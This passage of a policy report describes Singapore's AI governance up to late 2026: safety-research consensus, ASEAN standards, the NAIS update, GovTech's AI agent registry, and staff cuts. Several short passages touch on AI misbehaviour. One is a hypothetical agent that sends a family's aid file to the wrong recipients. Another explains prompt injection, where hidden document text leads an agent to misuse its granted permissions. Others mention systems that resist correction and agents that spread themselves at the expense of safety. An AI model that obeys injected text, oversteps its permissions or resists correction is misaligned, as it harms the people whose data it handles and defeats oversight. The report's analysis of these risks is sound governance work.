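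The institute does much of its work with other countries. In a joint exercise published in 2025, it and partners from countries including Japan, Britain and Kenya tested language models in ten languages. They found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of using a second model to grade the answers also varied, so human reviewers still have to check the grading. This work is useful for Southeast Asia, where many people will use models in languages that developers have tested less than English. A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Singapore has also signed an agreement with Britain on safety research, standards and testing (Thian, in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*).

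On 26 April 2025 IMDA, with the ministry's support, brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments for a one-day meeting on safety research (Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*). An earlier conference, in December 2023, had produced 12 broad questions about the future of AI. This time Teo wanted "a roadmap for global AI safety research" (Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). She thought the work was more urgent because models could now plan and carry out complex tasks, and because the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had fallen by over 99% since late 2022.

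The meeting led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025. It divides the field into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** is about measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause, for example through audits and tests for dangerous abilities.
- **Development** is about building systems that are trustworthy from the start. Researchers have to specify what a system should do, design it to do that and verify that it does.
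- **Control** is about monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when something goes wrong, including when the system resists correction.

The areas are meant to back one another up. If a test misses a dangerous ability, careful design may keep the system from using it, and if the design fails too, monitoring may catch the problem in time.

The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell from American universities, and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Agreement among them is valuable when the United States and China are competing over AI. But the participants agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid. The document does not commit governments to adopting rules or companies to funding the research. It is not known whether Chng attended.

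### Why a small state works through shared standards

Teo likes to explain Singapore's interest in AI safety by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but millions of travellers pass through its airport, so it has to care how aircraft are built and maintained and how air traffic is managed. It likewise depends on AI systems made in other countries. Lim notes that a small, open economy's laws alone cannot change how the most advanced models are built. The comparison makes AI seem somewhat more mature than it is, because aviation has binding international standards and long experience of what makes planes crash. Teo acknowledged in 2025 that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage.

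She also rejects the idea that a country can gain control over AI by keeping everything within its borders. She thinks this is unachievable and would cut many countries off from the best applications, which come from elsewhere. She sees cooperation as the alternative. Allen and colleagues think Singapore prefers technical standards and non-binding rules partly because they help it find a path between the United States and China. The government holds talks on AI governance with both countries.

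Singapore led the work on the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which the ten-member Southeast Asian group issued in early 2024. The guide is voluntary, and Allen and colleagues think Singapore's own approach influenced it. *Governing AI* describes it as a signal to developers and policymakers elsewhere to keep the region's needs in mind. Teo wants ASEAN to start with problems its ministers already face, such as abusive AI images and cyberattacks, because they may lose interest if the discussion seems too theoretical. This is sensible diplomacy, though it could lower the priority of less visible risks from advanced models.

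Singapore also convenes the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries at the United Nations. In 2022 the forum added a digital programme, now called the Digital Forum of Small States. Through it, Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI playbook for small countries. The playbook collects advice on using AI and on coping with limited resources and weak governance. Small governments can borrow from it instead of writing their own guidance, and large developers may pay more attention to a shared position than to separate ones from each country.

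Shared standards also have a commercial purpose. If other countries accept a safety test done in Singapore, a company need not repeat it in each market, but Lim warns that testing becomes just another cost if every country demands its own audit and label. Singapore has worked with the United States to align their frameworks, but Southeast Asia is further behind. ASEAN governments planned to sign a digital economy agreement in late 2026, and Lim thought it could help if the final text covered AI testing. Goh (2026) reports in *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* that Singapore also intends to use its turn as ASEAN chair to align the region's approaches to AI governance.

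## Since April 2026: heading the digital ministry as AI agents enter government

On 1 April 2026 Chng became the most senior civil servant for digital development, Smart Nation and cybersecurity. In 2023 the government was working out how its officers should use a chatbot. By 2026 it was preparing to give them AI agents, which can send emails and change files on their own. It had also tied AI more closely to economic policy, under a new council led by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong.

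Ministers announced these policies. Chng's known public statements since taking the post are from an on-stage conversation with an American official in May and a letter to GovTech's staff in July.

### The strategy update of May 2026

Teo launched an update to NAIS 2.0 on 20 May at ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore. It was a "double-click" rather than a reboot, Teo (2026) said in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*. The vision and the ten enablers stayed, although "placemaking" became "ecosystem integration". The Singapore government (2026) set a new priority for each one:

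| Enabler | Priority | Main target or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Transform four sectors through "AI missions" and spread AI to other firms | Help 10,000 small and medium-sized firms over three years |
| Government | Make AI a routine part of public work | An AI literacy course for every officer |
| Research | Fund basic and applied research and train researchers | Over S$1 billion from 2025 to 2030 |
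| Talent | Train "AI bilingual" people, who know both their own field and AI | 100,000 such workers over three years, plus new skills for 40,000 technology professionals |
| Capabilities | Raise AI skills across the workforce | Six months of free premium AI tools for people who take selected courses |
| Ecosystem integration | Connect researchers, companies and agencies | An AI park called Kampong AI |
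| Compute | Secure enough computing power despite limits on energy and land | A new supercomputer, ASPIRE 2B |
| Data | Open up the data that the four sectors need | A library of data for languages that AI models handle poorly |
| Trusted environment | Strengthen governance, testing and public confidence | Assess the need for a law covering AI in every sector |
| Leader in thought and action | Bring countries together across political divides | Practical help for neighbours when Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 |

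The four missions are the main addition. Wong announced them in his 2026 budget, and the National AI Council, which he has chaired since February, directs them. The missions extend well beyond MDDI, since other ministries are responsible for hospitals and airports, so it helps that the prime minister chairs the council.

In advanced manufacturing, the government wants AI to shorten product development and improve supply chains. The finance mission includes fighting financial crime and testing new kinds of cross-border payment. The connectivity mission aims to move more aircraft, ships and goods through a country short of land and workers. In healthcare, AI would support diagnosis and help hospitals cope with an ageing population.

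The government chose these sectors largely to compete for companies. Teo admitted that Singapore's domestic market might not attract much attention on its own. The country can offer difficult problems, good data and a place to test solutions that might sell elsewhere. Changi Airport's new terminal, for example, will add capacity for about 50 million passengers a year, and the airport will need a new air traffic system to handle the extra flights. A company that builds one for Changi could offer it to other airports. Chng had made a similar case for medical AI at EDB, but no comment by him on the missions has been found.

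Most of the investment is private. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029. The four sectors produced around 40% of GDP in 2025, but that figure doesn't indicate how much AI will add to them. The government has set targets for how many firms and workers its programmes will reach, but none for the missions' effects on output, wages or patients' health.

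The Singapore government also warned of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a few firms and workers pull far ahead of the rest. Its own figures give some reason to worry, because the gap in AI use between larger and smaller firms widened from about 40 percentage points in 2023 to 48 in 2024. Use rose from 4.2% to 14.5% among small and medium-sized firms and from 44% to 62.5% among larger ones. The missions favour sectors that are already strong, so avoiding such outcomes depends heavily on the programme for 10,000 smaller firms.

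### Chng's conversation with Jacob Helberg

The morning after the launch, Chng shared a stage for 20 minutes with Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary, according to ATxSG's *Video On Demand* (2026). Helberg argued that Southeast Asian countries should treat American and allied AI as common infrastructure and spend their own money on local data and applications. Building everything at home, he said, would mean "competing for the last technology, not the next one".

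GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* (2026) reported that Chng mostly asked questions. When he asked what success would look like, Helberg said the United States should offer its partners concrete products and measure how many they adopt. Chng then asked what governments should do to turn AI into productivity gains, and remarked that Helberg seemed "more optimistic about AI and jobs than most". Helberg cited American unemployment of about 4% and Singapore's low unemployment despite its wide use of AI.

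Chng's remark compares Helberg with other people, so it does not show what Chng himself expects. Helberg's answer is weak evidence about the future because most firms are still experimenting with AI, and today's unemployment rate cannot show what will happen once they reorganise around it.

### AI agents for 150,000 public officers

GovTech is building a platform called AI Assistant Desk, or Desk, to give every public officer a secure digital assistant. Some officers were testing it by mid-2026, and GovTech planned a wider release later that year, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026).

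Desk will include a registry of agents that records who owns each one and what it does, as GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) also reported. The registry addresses the risk that agents will act faster than anyone can follow, with nobody clearly responsible for them. It implements part of Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents.

Suppose an officer asks an agent to arrange a meeting about a family's application for financial aid. The agent reads the officer's email, finds a free hour and sends the invitation, but attaches the family's file and copies in people who should not see it. The registry would let officials trace the mistake to that agent and its owner, but it would not have stopped the invitation from going out.

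GovTech could set rules in Desk that forbid agents to delete files or to email people outside the government, and that cap the number of recipients. Because these rules are separate from outside companies' AI tools, they stay in force when GovTech adds or replaces one. The government also has Litmus, which tests AI systems for safety risks before release, and Sentinel, which keeps them within set limits once they are running.

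Even together, these measures leave gaps. The registry cannot track an agent that an officer runs elsewhere without registering it. An agent can also do damage through actions the rules allow, such as entering the wrong income on an aid application. Someone could also hide instructions in a document that an agent reads and obeys, an attack known as prompt injection, causing the agent to misuse permissions its owner had properly given it.

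Scale is another difficulty. Officers have already built more than 31,000 custom chatbots on AIBots, a government platform. If they create agents as freely, nobody will be able to read all the records, and GovTech will need automatic checks to flag suspicious ones. Naming an owner solves only part of the accountability problem that Ong and Allen raised in 2023. It establishes whom to ask about a mistake, but the owner may have had no realistic chance of noticing it.

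Jasmin Lau, the minister of state in charge of GovTech, worried that officers might start using AI by reflex and stop questioning what it produced. Some were adding AI to their work because their bosses wanted it, Lau (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall*. She also told staff that GovTech's leaders, including "PS Kai Fong", agreed on the agency's direction, though the warning about AI was her own.

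### Training officers and redesigning their work

Chan Chun Sing, the coordinating minister for public services, announced an Institute of Digital Government on 3 July. The government would set it up with the Civil Service College from September 2026 to teach digital, data and AI skills to more than 150,000 officers. Chan (2026) said in *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing at Public Service Festival* that permanent secretaries and ministers would also have access to training.

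Chan also asked every agency to choose one process that takes far too much time, money or staff, and to rethink it from end to end. Officers would have to ask why each step exists before deciding whether to use AI there. Chng's 2023 essay had gone further, but changes to a single process are easier to check because an agency can compare its cost and quality before and after.

One of Chan's examples shows what such a check could look like. The Central Provident Fund Board, which runs the state pension scheme, uses AI to transcribe and summarise phone calls. Chan said this saves 20,000 hours a year, about the working time of ten people. The share of problems solved on the first call rose from 87% to 93%, and satisfaction held steady at 98%. This is better evidence than the estimates of time saved by Pair because it includes service quality. It is still unclear how much of the improvement came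 from AI rather than other changes at the board.

### Chng's letter to GovTech staff

Chng wrote to GovTech's roughly 3,900 employees on 15 July to explain why the agency was cutting jobs. In the letter, which GovTech (2026) also sent to the media, he said the agency had to stop managing projects built by contractors and start owning and running its products. Contractors work well when an agency can specify its goals in advance. But a service like Singpass, the national digital identity, needs constant improvement and defence against attack, and Chng wanted people inside GovTech to be accountable for that.

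"This is not an AI-driven downsizing exercise," Chng wrote. He said the shift had started years before the current wave of AI, and he expected GovTech to employ more people once it was complete. There is good evidence for his account. The affected jobs were largely in project and vendor management, and The Straits Times found about 290 GovTech vacancies that day, as reprinted in Tabla's *GovTech retrenches 93 staff; 7% to 9% of roles to be affected* (2026). In August MDDI (2026) told Parliament that GovTech had spent several years changing its mix of staff through hiring and natural departures, but that this had been too slow. AI may still have affected the timing, since AI coding tools make it cheaper to build software in-house, but neither Chng nor the ministry gave that as a reason.

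GovTech planned three rounds of changes over two years, and had completed two reviews by late October, according to Koh (2026), in *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second wave of layoffs*:

| Review | Kept or redeployed | Offered retraining | Laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 102 | 110 | 93 |
| October 2026 | 106 | 106 | 38 |

The share of reviewed staff who lost their jobs fell from 30% to 15%. GovTech had forecast that the whole exercise would affect 7% to 9% of roles. If that means layoffs, the total would be roughly 270 to 350, compared with 131 so far. It cannot mean everyone under review, because the first two rounds alone covered 555 people, about 14% of the workforce.

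Members of Parliament asked why a growing agency could not retrain more people or take longer. Chng had already written in the letter that GovTech could have waited for people to leave, but that critical systems would get older with each year of delay. He also refused to put staff through months of retraining without a real job at the end. He wrote that he and the GovTech leadership team had made the decisions and that he stood behind them.

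This is a coherent defence, though much of the burden falls on the people who lost their jobs. They receive a month's salary for each year of service, up to 25 years, plus three months' pay, or about eight months' salary for someone with the median service of 5.4 years. Chng also promised that GovTech would look at whether a role had a future and would not rank people by performance. MDDI later explained that GovTech had also assessed each officer's competencies and readiness for the new roles, which is still a judgement about the person, though different from ranking past performance.

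The ministry will judge results by how well GovTech supports its officers, whether it gains the skills it needs and whether its services become more secure and reliable. It has not set numerical targets for these criteria. At GovTech's anniversary dinner in November, Wong said policymakers and technologists need to work together much earlier, CNA reported in *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026).

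### Cyberattacks and AI safety

Chng warned in his letter that old government systems become harder to secure, and AI makes this more pressing because attackers can use it too. GovTech is developing an AI tool that would try to break into some 2,000 government systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, told The Straits Times that a manual test can take a couple of months, while AI could test continuously. GovTech has used automated tests since January 2026, after the espionage group UNC3886 attacked Singapore's telecommunications companies in 2025. Faster testing will help only if agencies can also fix the weaknesses it finds, which is harder in old software. GovTech is modernising more than 50 systems.

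The ministry is also reviewing its cybersecurity standards and giving more help to companies that run critical infrastructure, according to MDDI's *COS 2026* (2026). No public statement by Chng on these measures has been found.

Teo set out the wider risks on 18 May, when Singapore held its second international meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 people from 12 countries attended, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell updated the Singapore Consensus to reflect newer AI such as agents. Teo's concerns included lost trust in what people see online, cyberattacks, effects on jobs, and dependence on a few foreign companies whose systems Singapore cannot fully inspect. She cited Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, as a prominent example of the cyber threat. She also mentioned studies of agents that try to spread themselves at the expense of safety.

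Her answer was partly commercial. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) argued that Singapore cannot outspend the largest countries, so it should attract companies by being trustworthy. She announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, because companies had been asking which ones they could trust. This commercial argument works well for a bank or hospital, which loses customers or harms patients when its AI fails. It gives a developer less reason to prevent a loss of control, because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Teo therefore also asked developers to be open about their systems' limits, and researchers to make AI easier to control.

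On 7 July Teo spoke at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Teo (2026) said in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue* that countries need reliable infrastructure, good data, skilled people and public trust to benefit from AI. She conceded that "so much is still unknown about AI risks" and compared governing AI to patiently tending a garden. Patience suits the slow work of agreeing on international standards, but Singapore planned to give agents to its own officers within months.
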